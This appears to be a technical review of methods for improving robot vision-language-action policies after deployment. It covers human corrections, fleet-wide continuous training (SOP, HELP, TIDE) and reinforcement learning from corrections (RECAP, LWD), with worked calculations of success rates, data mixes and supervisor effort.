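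A variant of MAMBA followed whichever expert would earn the most if left to finish alone. It failed with two or more experts, even though it had access to the rewards. It has the same problem as in the three-step plug task, because the cart keeps moving between the experts' ranges and no expert can finish alone. Selective sampling avoids this by relying on the experts' confidence, but confidence is a good guide only if people are unsure where they perform badly. These experts acted at random outside their range, so their confidence was low there. A supervisor who consistently oversteers would have a large margin, meaning high confidence, despite being wrong.

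### What human supervisors can't provide

In MAMBA, an expert takes over at a random moment and finishes the task. If an attempt lasts 300 steps, each noisy measurement of one person's value requires 150 steps of human control on average. By the formula in MAPS, reducing Ben's bonus to 0.1 in a single state would take about 740 such finishes. Real value networks generalise between states and need far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

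The algorithms also need to be able to query any expert at any time, but a supervisor may be busy or off shift. Rewards are easy to record when a plug either fits or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a towel is well folded.

Another assumption is that experts don't change. The Maniformer operators at least doubled their output within weeks, so old measurements would underrate them. An algorithm like MAPS might have stopped calling an operator before they became good. Liu and colleagues' implementation stores a limited amount of data per expert and discards the oldest, which helps only if it still calls that expert now and then.

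Finally, selective sampling assumes that the expert's behaviour belongs to the known class F. This assumption fails when a supervisor can see a block outside the camera's view, because no model given only the robot's observations can predict their answers. Even when the assumption holds, searching F for every plausible alternative is practical only for simple classes such as linear models. The cart experiment used a network with four hidden neurons, whereas a VLA has billions of parameters.

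### When corrections beat demonstrations

Any method of asking experts should be compared with collecting more demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that asking has no general advantage when the expert is deterministic, the learner can copy the expert exactly, and expert effort is measured in whole demonstrations. Other results apply when one of these conditions is changed.

**Noisy experts.** Sekhari and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which a learner that sees only a noisy expert's demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the expert slips with probability η at each step, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as (1 − η)^−(H+2). With 10% slips, this factor is about 10 for 20 steps and about 46,000 for 100 steps, because only about one in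 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps would contain no slip.

If the learner acts and the expert only labels, a slip by the expert spoils one label but doesn't send the robot off course. If the expert is deterministic apart from these slips, and the slips are not too frequent, the number of labelled attempts need not grow with H. Sriraman and colleagues' experiments used arithmetic and language models, not robots.

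This result favours labelling, which people did badly in Laskey and colleagues' study. When people take over instead, their slips move the robot, so the result for labels doesn't apply. The exponential factor is also a worst case, since a supervisor can often correct a slip on the next step.

**Experts the learner can't copy.** In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner that can query the expert needs to represent only the expert's value function, meaning how much reward each action leads to if the expert continues from there. This is not enough in general when the learner has only demonstrations. At a fork where both directions lead to equal reward, the value function gives them the same number, whereas copying the expert requires reproducing how often they go each way. The learner also doesn't need to observe rewards.

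In simulated control tasks, the OVI algorithm did better than DAgger and plain imitation, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. But its bound on the number of questions grows with the fourth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16.

In an unstable system, small disturbances grow by themselves, as when a walking robot starts to tip over. Simchowitz and colleagues show that without interaction, errors in such systems can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever the learning method. In stable systems, plain imitation can avoid this if the demonstrations are varied enough.

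For a fleet, the most practical comparison is in human hours. Li and Zhang's condition that C, the relative human time per requested label, must be well below R/μ also indicates roughly how much requesting labels helps. For the same total human time, their bound on lost reward is smaller than the one for plain imitation by a factor of R/(Cμ). If a task is worth 100 points (R) and a mistake loses at most 10 (μ), the advantage is 3.3-fold at C = 3 and disappears at C = 10.

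They also analyse the usual order in a fleet, where demonstrations come first and questions later. Before asking any questions, their combined algorithm discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of demonstrations or questions alone, whichever is better, and in one constructed task it needs less data than either would alone.

Nobody seems to have measured C for robot supervisors, but the burden formula from *ThriftyDAgger* gives a rough idea. If each switch to human control adds 10 steps of delay, a takeover of 5 steps takes 15 steps of the person's time, so C is 3. For a takeover of 20 steps, C is 1.5. But Li and Zhang's bound assumes that each label comes from a separate attempt by the learner, and 20 consecutive steps under a person's control contain much less new information than 20 such labels, so the longer takeover isn't necessarily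 a better use of the person's time.

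## SOP: ten robots corrected by people and updated within minutes

Earlier fleets of real robots, such as ARMADA's, mostly learned in rounds, with the policy retrained at the end of each one. Until then, supervisors keep correcting mistakes they have already shown the robots how to avoid. Suppose ten robots each miss the same kind of grasp four times an hour, and a few corrections would fix it. Supervisors would correct that grasp 320 times if retraining happened after an eight-hour shift, but only about seven times if a new policy arrived after ten minutes.

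*SOP* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a system designed to shorten this delay. SOP stands for scalable online post-training. The robots keep working while a central computer trains their shared VLA on the latest attempts and sends new weights back "within minutes".

### From a takeover to new weights

1. All robots run the same VLA while people watch. A person who sees a failure coming takes over, as in human-gated DAgger.
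2. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the whole recording, including any corrections, and a message queue notifies the central learner.
3. The learner trains continuously on a mix of new attempts and older data. It updates the vision and action parts of the network and leaves the language model unchanged.
4. After every 25 training steps, it publishes the new weights, a file of about 780 megabytes.
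5. Each robot loads the latest weights before its next attempt.

Training is asynchronous, so no robot waits for the learner or keeps it waiting. Robots load new weights only between attempts, so that a single policy produces each attempt. Since an attempt at folding laundry can last 500 seconds, a robot may be acting on weights that are more than eight minutes old. If the connection fails, the queue tries again, so a correction arrives late instead of getting lost.

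### The mix of fresh and old data

If the learner trained only on the latest attempts, the policy could forget what it had learned from the original demonstrations. If it trained mostly on old data, the corrections would have little effect. SOP sets the mix according to how badly the policy currently fits each kind of data:

share of fresh data = exp(α L_on) / (exp(α L_on) + exp(L_off))

L_on is the recent average training loss on online data, which comes from the working fleet, and L_off is the loss on the older, offline data. The boost factor α gives the online loss extra weight. With α = 2, an online loss of 0.5 and an offline loss of 0.3, the share of training examples drawn from the fleet's recent work is e^1.0/(e^1.0 + e^0.3) = 2.72/(2.72 + 1.35), or about 0.67. Once the policy has learned from the corrections and the online loss has fallen to 0.1, the share drops to about 0.48.

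The loss can also be high because supervisors correct the robots differently. If two supervisors steer a robot around opposite sides of an obstacle, even a policy that has learned both routes will have a higher loss there, because it can't predict which one the next example will follow. The rule would then keep the share of fresh data high although there was nothing left to learn. None of SOP's experiments varied the supervisors, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

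*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a rule for continuous training that does the opposite, giving high-loss examples less influence. It multiplies each example's influence by exp(−L/τ), where L is the loss and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.5 keeps 37% of its influence, while one with a loss of 0.1 keeps 82%. Unfamiliar recoveries therefore change the policy slowly at first, which protects the skills it already has. However, the paper's robot experiments used ordinary training in rounds, so they don't show which treatment works better.

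Other systems use a fixed ratio of old to new data. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) uses equal amounts of each and sends out new weights every 100 steps. TIDE, a one-robot system from October 2026, draws five sixths of its examples from new data. SOP's rule, with α = 2 and an offline loss of 0.3, would produce that share only if the online loss reached about 0.95.

### Three hours on three kinds of task

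In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots trained one shared policy for three hours. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. The policy started from π0.5, a pretrained VLA that the SOP team had already adapted with 160 hours of data on these tasks.

With human-gated corrections, the final success rates on the three task families were 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. The grocery tests had 200 trials, and the other two families had 50 each. With 50 trials, 48 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The grocery tests used 40 kinds of object, and typically about 70% of them had also appeared during the three hours of training.

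SOP also worked with RECAP, the reinforcement-learning method that ROVE outperformed, but RECAP's success rate on groceries was clearly lower than that of human-gated DAgger. Both methods did better with SOP than without it. AgiBot describes the original human-gated DAgger as limited to a single machine. If the comparison used that version, SOP changed both the number of robots and the speed of updating, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

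SOP also roughly doubled throughput, the number of attempts completed per hour. This includes attempts that failed or timed out, so a robot that quickly dropped every item could score well. The measure also excludes the time people spent resetting the scene.

According to AgiBot, the trained robots then worked for over 36 hours without human intervention. They must have made mistakes in that time, because even with a 98% success rate and the full 500 seconds per attempt, a robot would fail about five times. Presumably the robots could carry on after these failures, as they could after folding a shirt badly.

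### Three hours of corrections or 80 hours of demonstrations

The SOP paper also tests whether more demonstrations would have worked as well. Adding the second half of the data, about 80 hours, to a policy adapted on the first half raised its success rate from 0.576 to 0.612. Three hours of SOP raised the success rate of the same kind of policy from 0.571 to 0.800.

An hour of SOP isn't directly comparable to an hour of demonstrations, because several robots worked at once under SOP. These smaller experiments used at most four robots, for a total of at most 12 robot-hours. Even assuming every robot had its own full-time supervisor, SOP raised the success rate about 40 times as much per hour of human work as demonstrations did.

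This ratio somewhat understates the value of the demonstrations, which also covered laundry and boxes, whereas the smaller experiments covered only groceries. If 50 of the 80 added hours were spent on groceries, the ratio falls to about 26. If each robot also needed a second full-time person to reset the scene, it would halve to 13. Corrections therefore have a large advantage under any plausible staffing.

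Demonstrations still mattered when the team repeated the experiment with policies adapted on 20, 80 and 160 hours of data. SOP improved all three, but the policies that started with more data ended with higher success rates. AgiBot concludes that learning after deployment mainly refines what the model has already learned.

### Wall-clock speed and sample efficiency

The SOP team trained a policy on the grocery task with one, two and four robots and measured how long it took to reach an 80% success rate. They describe the speed-up from adding robots as approximately linear.

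| Robots | Time to 80% success | Time if scaling were linear | Total robot time | Success rate after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 min | 173.6 min | 174 min | 0.805 |
| 2 | 126.5 min | 86.8 min | 253 min | 0.887 |
| 4 | 71.7 min | 43.4 min | 287 min | 0.925 |

Four robots reached the same success rate 2.4 times as fast as one, where linear scaling would have made them four times as fast. They therefore needed 65% more robot time in total, so the larger fleet had lower sample efficiency. One likely reason is that several robots can get the same correction before the first correction reaches the learner, which is the redundancy that ASA tries to avoid.

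But redundancy alone would make the second doubling of the fleet less useful than the first, and it was more useful. Going from one robot to two made learning 1.4 times as fast, and going from two to four made it another 1.8 times as fast. Chance probably played a part. The team report no repeated sessions, and the single robot reached 80% only six minutes before the end, finishing at 80.5%. With 200 trials, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a slightly unlucky test could have left the single robot with no recorded time for reaching 80%.

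AgiBot adds that it compared the fleet sizes "with the same total amount of data transmitted". This seems inconsistent with equal training times, because four robots would normally produce about four times as much data as one in the same period. If the amounts were equal, the larger fleet's advantage must come from the variety of its data. AgiBot does suggest that data from several robots keeps the policy from overfitting to the peculiarities of one machine.

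A company whose robots are working anyway may care only about elapsed time, since the extra robot time costs it little. Someone who has to set up robots specially for training will care more about total robot time. The team leaves open whether the scaling holds for much larger fleets, such as the 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026).

### The unreported human time

SOP does not report how many people supervised the robots or how often they took over, even in its technical appendix. We therefore can't calculate how much the robots improved per hour of human effort, or tell whether a larger fleet saves human time. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four robots took 72. If each robot had its own supervisor, the four-robot fleet needed 287 minutes of human time, more than the single robot. If one person supervised the whole fleet, it needed 72 minutes, less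 than half the single robot's total.

Resets could easily take more time than corrections. If each attempt lasts two minutes and a person then needs 20 seconds to put everything back, ten robots would need about 86 minutes of resetting per hour, more than one person can do. The true figure may be much lower, because SOP's laundry and box robots can sometimes fetch the next garment or sheet of cardboard themselves.

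HELP, developed at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a reported staff of two people for twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets them, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help. The other sits at a fixed station with a virtual-reality headset and steers whichever robot the system connects. Zhai and colleagues separate the roles because learning to steer well can take weeks or months, and a skilled operator should not spend time walking around and tidying up.

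The person on the floor is also well placed to choose what the fleet learns. After watching the robots run the same policy for hours, they know where it tends to fail and can set up those situations on purpose. Their key presses also train a model to predict when a takeover is necessary, so the software can gradually start making some of those decisions.

HELP's policies reached success rates of 80–95% on four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker into a refrigerator. Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of human labour and time, but they measure the policies by success rate, successful tasks per hour and progress before failure, none of which includes the hours the two people worked.

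### Do the quick updates themselves help?

A study with one robot separates the effect of quick updates from that of fleet size. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built TIDE, which also trains a large pretrained policy while the robot works and loads new weights between attempts. For comparison, they kept the policy fixed while collecting corrections for the same length of time, then trained it for the same number of steps.

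The final policies were about equally good. In 20 trials per task, TIDE's policy had the same number of successes as the other method's at inserting a screwdriver bit, one more on each of two towel tasks, and two more at packing a chain into a box. Both methods improved the policy more than an equal amount of extra demonstrations did. Updating during the session made the improved policy available sooner, but there is little sign that it made the final policy better.

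Quick updates may matter more for long tasks. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), which covers folding a box and hanging up a jacket, the robot completed 7% of the task on average before any corrections, 51% after one round and 80% after two. Each round let the robot reach later stages, where it made new mistakes for people to correct. TIDE's sessions lasted less than an hour per task, so the robot's mistakes had less time to change.

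A supervisor may have to do little of the work by hand. In TIDE's screwdriver task, a person controlled the robot for 48 seconds, or 3.69% of the 21.6 minutes it spent moving. But the person also had to watch throughout and confirm every success, so the session took far more of their time.

The 48 seconds of human control supply about 42% of all training examples, because five sixths of the examples come from the new data and half of those come from human control. A single bad correction lasting five seconds would make up about 4% of all examples. This makes efficient use of good corrections, but bad ones have little chance to average out.

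Computation could become a bottleneck in a larger fleet. TIDE runs 0.2 training steps per recorded frame, and each step takes 0.4 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors. The 38,839 frames from the screwdriver task needed about 52 minutes of training, more than twice as long as the robot had been moving. Ten robots would produce data ten times as fast, so the learner would have to train less on each frame or use more processors.

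### Going back before going on

Supervisors can also make each correction more useful by following two rules from *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The first is to steer the robot back to a familiar position and complete the current step from there. The second is to end the attempt after the correction, since the robot would otherwise continue from a situation the supervisor had helped to create.

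The policy learns to imitate both the return and the second try. Returning is usually easier, because a robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable ways but can insert it correctly in only a few. Suppose the policy succeeds at a step on 60% of tries. If it can always return to a good position, its chance of succeeding within three tries is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If each return works only 90% of the time, that chance is still about 89%.

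With five hours of data, RaC's policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The two systems used different robots and networks, so better data can't explain all of the eighteenfold difference in hours. RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations that Hu and colleagues collected on their own robots. It also did better than human-gated DAgger, whose supervisors mostly continued the task. In a simulated assembly task, they recorded three to ten times as many steps of continuing as of going back.

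The robot can also go back automatically. In May 2025, before SOP, *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presented an AgiBot system that stores the robot's last three seconds of motion and can replay them in reverse, so that the supervisor takes over from the earlier position. On average, this approach needed 44.5% as many frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance.

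With rewinding, the policy trains only on the part the person controls, so it never learns how to go back by itself. Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with taking over directly on a sandwich-assembly task, using the average share of steps completed as the score. When the initial policy succeeded 20% of the time, taking over directly led to a score of 0.69 and rewinding first led to 0.50. When the initial policy succeeded 80% of the time, rewinding was better, with 0.91 against 0.84. A weak policy apparently needs to see how to recover from mistakes, whereas a strong one gains more from clean examples of the step it got wrong.

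*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) extends the rewind to a maximum of five seconds and lets the operator choose how far back to go. It then gradually shifts control of the robot's hand from the software to the operator over two seconds. This should reduce the jerky, hesitant starts of takeovers that ROVE tries to filter out.

In another test of Genie Centurion, one person supervised two robots. A model called Task Sentinel checked whether each step was complete and requested help if a step took too long. Wang and colleagues report a collection efficiency of 1.86 out of a possible 2 with a policy that succeeded 40% of the time, and 1.92 with one that succeeded 80%.

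These numbers show only that the robots rarely waited for the person. With the weaker policy, a person controlled 47% of the recorded frames. At that rate, two robots would keep one person busy about 94% of the time, leaving too little time for a third. With the stronger policy, the share was 27%, so one person could serve at most three or four robots, even if no two robots ever needed help at the same moment.

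### Learning from the robot's own actions

Most of a fleet's data comes from the robots acting on their own, and human-gated DAgger normally discards that data, which can be wasteful. The 80% in *Pixel-UMI* came from training on whole attempts, while training on the corrections alone gave 70%.

Mixing human actions with the robot's own doesn't always help. On the screwdriver task, Gu and colleagues measured 67.5% task progress when they trained on new human actions only, and 65.0% when they added the robot's actions without distinguishing them. In TIDE, each stretch of actions is labeled during training as produced by a person or by the robot, and the policy is always given the "human" label in use. With these labels, progress was 80.0%. Unlike ROVE's ratings, the labels take no extra work to produce, but they identify only who acted and not how well, so a clumsy supervisor's actions get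 the preferred label too.

The robot's own attempts can also contain bad habits, even when they succeed. Hu and colleagues found that RaC's successful attempts took longer than those of other methods because the robot went back and tried again. HELP's policies also became slower after the first round of corrections, though they succeeded more often. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained a model to cut the robots' attempts into pieces. The model keeps the pieces that make progress or recover from an error, and removes errors and idle time.

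On the refrigerator task, successes per hour rose from 10 to 19 after the first round and to 42 after the second. By then the policy was producing many good attempts of its own, and the robots more often completed the task without first making a mistake. Across the four tasks, adding the selected pieces multiplied the gain in throughput by 1.2 to 3.4 compared with training on the same number of corrections alone.

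## Learning While Deploying: corrections as data for reinforcement learning

Imitation learning can include the robot's own good attempts, but a failed attempt offers little to copy unless a person stepped in. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn more reward, so it can use failures as well as successes and evaluate a correction by its outcome.

The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of the many actions in an attempt caused the result. *π∗0.6* (2025), an announcement by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it because of that earlier grasp. A supervisor who takes over at the machine shows the robot how to insert a badly held filter holder, but doesn't show it how to pick the holder up properly.

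### RECAP: a label on every action

The company's method, RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), came before ROVE and scores actions in much the same way. It trains a value function on all the attempts so far, including failed ones, and calculates each action's advantage over the next 50 steps, or one second. For an attempt that will succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left.

If a bad grasp raises the predicted number of remaining steps from 900 to 1,000, the advantage is −50 − 1,000 + 900 = −150. RECAP therefore penalizes the grasp immediately, as long as the value function can predict from the images that the angle will cause trouble.

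The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy succeeded but was slow, they let only about 10% qualify. As in ROVE, the VLA trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and it is always given the positive label when it controls the robot.

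During training, the software leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the same network also learns how the robot acts without it. Combining the two versions can exaggerate the difference:

π̂(a) ∝ π(a) × (π(a | positive) / π(a))^β

Suppose the unlabelled policy grasps from above half the time and from the side half the time, while 80% of the positive grasps are from above. The robot then grasps from above 80% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 2. The team mostly kept β at 1, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

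RECAP labels the robot's own actions by their estimated advantage but always gives human corrections the positive label, which assumes that the supervisor acted well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, concede that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over is disruptive. They add that the value function could in principle label corrections too, as ROVE does. In their view, corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot things it would not try by itself, but speed and fine detail have to come from practice. When the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the expert who collected the data, corrections became hard to give.

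### What practice added

Compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The team used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four robots, raised throughput by 50%. This is the clearest evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts, although people still had to judge the results and reset the scene. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round and then roughly doubled in the second, so the method would have appeared to fail if the team had stopped after one round.

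The contribution of the corrections is harder to determine. In the 2026 version, Amin and colleagues report that a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections alone did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than one that also learned from autonomous attempts. But this is the task on which they describe improving the policy without corrections, so it is a poor test of the corrections' value. They observe that the relative value of corrections and autonomous attempts depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

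A similar doubt applies to an experiment that used RECAP to train a robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up. The policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, this result came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for the experiment.

### A distribution of action values

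RECAP alternates between collecting data and retraining. In *Learning while Deploying* (LWD), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at AgiBot, present a reinforcement-learning system that keeps updating one shared policy while 16 two-armed robots work. It exchanges recordings and new weights with the robots in the same way as SOP.

The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999 per step and 30 steps per second, a guaranteed success four minutes away has a value of 0.9999^7200, or about 0.49, so faster successes score higher.

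LWD trains two networks to estimate values. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that follows if the robot performs the action chunk a, one second of movement, in state s. The second network predicts how the critic's values are distributed over the actions that people and robots have actually taken in such states. The critic's training target for each recorded chunk is

y = r + γ³⁰ × q_τ(s′),

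where r is the reward during the chunk, s′ is the state afterwards, and q_τ is the τ-quantile of the predicted distribution, the value that a share τ of the recorded actions do not exceed.

A fairly high quantile serves the same purpose as the expectile in ROVE, which is to estimate value on the assumption that the robot will act about as well as the better recorded actions. Taking the maximum over all possible actions would often select an untried action whose value the critic overestimates.

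How high the quantile should be depends on the state, and LWD sets it to

τ = τ₀ − 0.3 × H,

within fixed limits. Here H is the normalised entropy of the distribution, which is 0 if all the probability is on one value and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 201 possible values. The team used a τ₀ of 0.6 for a first stage of training on stored data and 0.9 once the fleet was working.

Suppose that in some state 60% of the recorded actions have a value of 0.2 and 40% have a value of 0.8. The average is 0.44 and H is 0.13. In the first stage, τ is 0.56 and the quantile is 0.2. Once the fleet is working, τ is 0.86 and the quantile is 0.8, so the critic now scores the state as if the robot will choose one of the good actions. If the values were spread evenly, τ would fall to 0.6.

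The entropy can be high because the critic has not learned the state yet, or because some supervisors handle it well and others badly. The formula adds the same caution in both cases. This caution is misplaced in the second case, because the good recordings already show that the state can be handled well.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution with expectile regression, which learns a single number, the fleet's average score on four long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The distribution alone can't explain this difference, because they prove that, for a fixed τ and ideal training, learning a distribution and reading off a quantile gives the same number as learning that quantile directly. The gain must come from using quantiles instead of expectiles, from adjusting τ, or from easier training. In the first stage, adjusting τ instead of holding it at 0.52 raised the average over all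 eight tasks from 0.84 to 0.88, though three tasks got slightly worse.

### From the critic to the robot's movements

LWD's policy is a flow policy, which turns noise into an action over several steps. The critic rates only the finished action, so the software has to translate that rating into changes along the whole path. Differentiating through every step would do this, but for a large VLA it is expensive and numerically unstable. LWD instead uses Q-learning with adjoint matching, a method by Li and Levine:

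1. A frozen copy of the policy, trained only by imitation, turns noise into an action chunk, and the software keeps the intermediate points.
2. The software computes the critic's gradient at the finished chunk. This is the change to the movement that would raise its estimated value fastest.
3. It carries the gradient back along the stored path to get a direction of improvement G at each intermediate point.
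4. At each point, the policy trains to predict the frozen copy's direction plus a share of G.

If u₀ is the frozen copy's direction and u is the new one, the last step trains the policy towards

u = u₀ + (σ²/2) × G/λ.

The schedule σ is fixed in advance and falls to zero at the finished action, and λ controls how far the policy may move away from the frozen copy. Suppose the numbers describe the gripper's height, and the critic gives higher values to lower positions. With u₀ = 0.50, σ² = 1, λ = 2 and G = −0.4, the new direction is 0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.40, so the finished movement ends a little lower.

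Ideally, repeated updates produce a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to its probability under the frozen copy times e^(Q/λ). With λ = 2, which the team used, the probability of an action with Q = 0.9 relative to one with Q = 0.3 rises by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. That is a small change for one second of movement, but a four-minute task contains 240 such choices.

RECAP can only learn which recorded actions to prefer, whereas the critic's gradient can lead to a movement that nobody has recorded. This could make the robot better than its supervisors, but it could also teach the robot bad movements if the critic misjudges unfamiliar ones. The frozen copy is meant to limit that risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit model of safety, which matters for robots that pour hot water and slice fruit.

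### What happens to a correction

When a supervisor takes over, LWD stores the correction in the same form as the robot's own actions: a state, an action chunk, a reward and the next state. It doesn't label the action as human. The critic works without that label because it learns from what the action led to. If a supervisor fumbles for two seconds, leaving the robot worse off, and then rescues the attempt over the next five, the critic gives low values to the first two seconds and high values to the rest. RECAP would treat all seven seconds as good.

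But the success label covers the whole attempt, so a rescue also makes the robot's preceding mistake look better. Suppose a robot spills tea leaves, and a person needs 20 extra seconds to put things right before the attempt succeeds. Discounting over those 20 seconds lowers the attempt's value by only about 6% (0.9999^600 = 0.94). The critic's estimate is right if the policy also learns to clear up the spill. Until then, the critic underestimates how bad spilling is, and the underestimate grows with the supervisors' skill. Q-OIL guards against a related problem by keeping its bonus for human actions out of future value.

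Mixed control also affects how quickly the effect of a success propagates back through an attempt. The target above extends one chunk ahead, so in a four-minute attempt, the effect of the final success has to pass through 240 targets to reach the first movement. In the first stage, Wang and colleagues therefore used targets that extended ten chunks ahead on long tasks, which cuts the number to 24.

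These long targets were less effective during fleet deployment, so the team went back to one chunk. They suggest a possible reason, which is that a ten-second stretch is more likely to begin under the robot's control and end under a person's. If the robot grasps a cup badly and a supervisor fixes the grasp three seconds later, a ten-second target gives the bad grasp credit for the repaired state. A one-second target ends before the supervisor steps in, though the value estimate at its end still partly reflects what supervisors tend to do next. The team did not test this explanation separately.

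### Sixteen robots, eight tasks

Four of the robots worked on four grocery restocking tasks. The other twelve worked in groups of three on four long tasks: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. A long task typically takes three to five minutes and has five to eight steps. One policy learned all eight tasks.

The first stage used 652.5 hours of stored data. About 337 hours were demonstrations, 128 were attempts by earlier policies, and 188 were "play", in which an operator deliberately explored how the tasks could go wrong. The fleet then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. Training drew about equally on old and new recordings.

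| Method | Groceries (average) | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Long tasks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (demonstrations only) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LWD, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| LWD, after fleet work | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

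LWD's final average over all eight tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for both human-gated DAgger and RECAP. It also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than the starting policy.

Only the grocery scores are success rates, although the paper's abstract also uses that term for the 0.95. On the long tasks, human raters gave each step 1 point if it succeeded, half a point if it was slightly imperfect or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot completed every step but earned half points on 18% of them, or that 9% of steps failed outright. In the second case, if failures were independent, the robot would complete every step of a six-step task in only about 57% of attempts.

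Imitation's results on long tasks were also much more uneven than its average suggests. Human-gated DAgger did very well at packing shoes but slightly worse than the starting policy at making tea. Wang and colleagues suspect that people's corrections were inconsistent and covered too few situations. RECAP showed nearly the reverse pattern, with large gains on tea and juice and none on shoes. Neither method was clearly better across the long tasks as a group.

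### Why SOP's comparison came out differently

In the SOP experiments, human-gated imitation beat RECAP on every group of tasks, with the widest gap on groceries. AgiBot attributed this to the difficulty of learning accurate values for a wide range of objects, whereas a correction directly shows the robot which item to take. In the LWD experiments, the two methods performed almost equally on groceries, and RECAP did slightly better on long tasks.

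The baselines had different data in the two studies. SOP fed RECAP new recordings continuously during three hours of fleet work. For LWD, the team ran RECAP in two separate rounds of about 60 autonomous robot-hours each. RECAP therefore got no new corrections, but it had about twice as much robot time as human-gated DAgger, whose roughly 60 robot-hours included corrections. The team also used one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues set one per task.

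The starting points or the tests probably changed too. AgiBot had earlier compared a shared RECAP policy with separate policies on two grocery tasks, to check that sharing didn't lower performance. The shared policy succeeded 80% of the time with open coolers and 75% with freezers, compared with 86% and 75% for the separate policies. In the later study, a shared RECAP policy succeeded 95% and 94% of the time on tasks with the same descriptions, and the starting policy already reached 95% with coolers. These differences between the studies are larger than most of the gaps between imitation and reinforcement learning that the two papers report.

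LWD also had more data to learn from, since neither baseline got the 316 hours of old attempts and play. With all its stored data, LWD scored 0.79 on long tasks before the fleet had done any new work, already more than human-gated DAgger reached with corrections. This isn't exactly unfair, since reinforcement learning is meant to use failed attempts and an imitator can't copy them. But about a third of LWD's final lead over DAgger on long tasks existed before the fleet started work. With expectile regression in place of the distribution, LWD scored 0.78, hardly better than RECAP's 0.77 despite the additional data. How the system learns values seems to matter more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

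An outside comparison supports this. *SimPT*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan, trained several methods on the same recordings of seven simulated two-armed tasks for the same number of steps. In 1,400 test attempts per method, human-gated DAgger succeeded 82.1% of the time, RECAP 76.5% and the starting policy 67.3%. The corrections came from a motion-planning program that restarted failed attempts from saved points and finished them. The training data included only successful corrections, so imitating all of them could do little harm. Human corrections would probably have narrowed the gap between DAgger and RECAP.

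The SimPT team trace part of RECAP's shortfall against imitation to its value function, which labels the same recordings it was trained on and can partly memorise how they ended. In one example, the predicted value rose before the gripper had closed on the object. The team split the recordings into five parts, labelled each part with a value function trained on the other four, and smoothed out rapid fluctuations. RECAP's success rate rose to 79.4%, still below imitation. On a real robot that plugged in a network cable, the same change raised RECAP's successes from 18 to 24 in 25 attempts, though the team did not test imitation there.

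RECAP was also more sensitive than imitation to where the corrections began. When the program restarted from points saved at fixed intervals, instead of from the latest stage of the task it could recover, RECAP's success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points and imitation's by 1.9. A fleet has less control over where corrections begin, because they start whenever a supervisor notices a problem.

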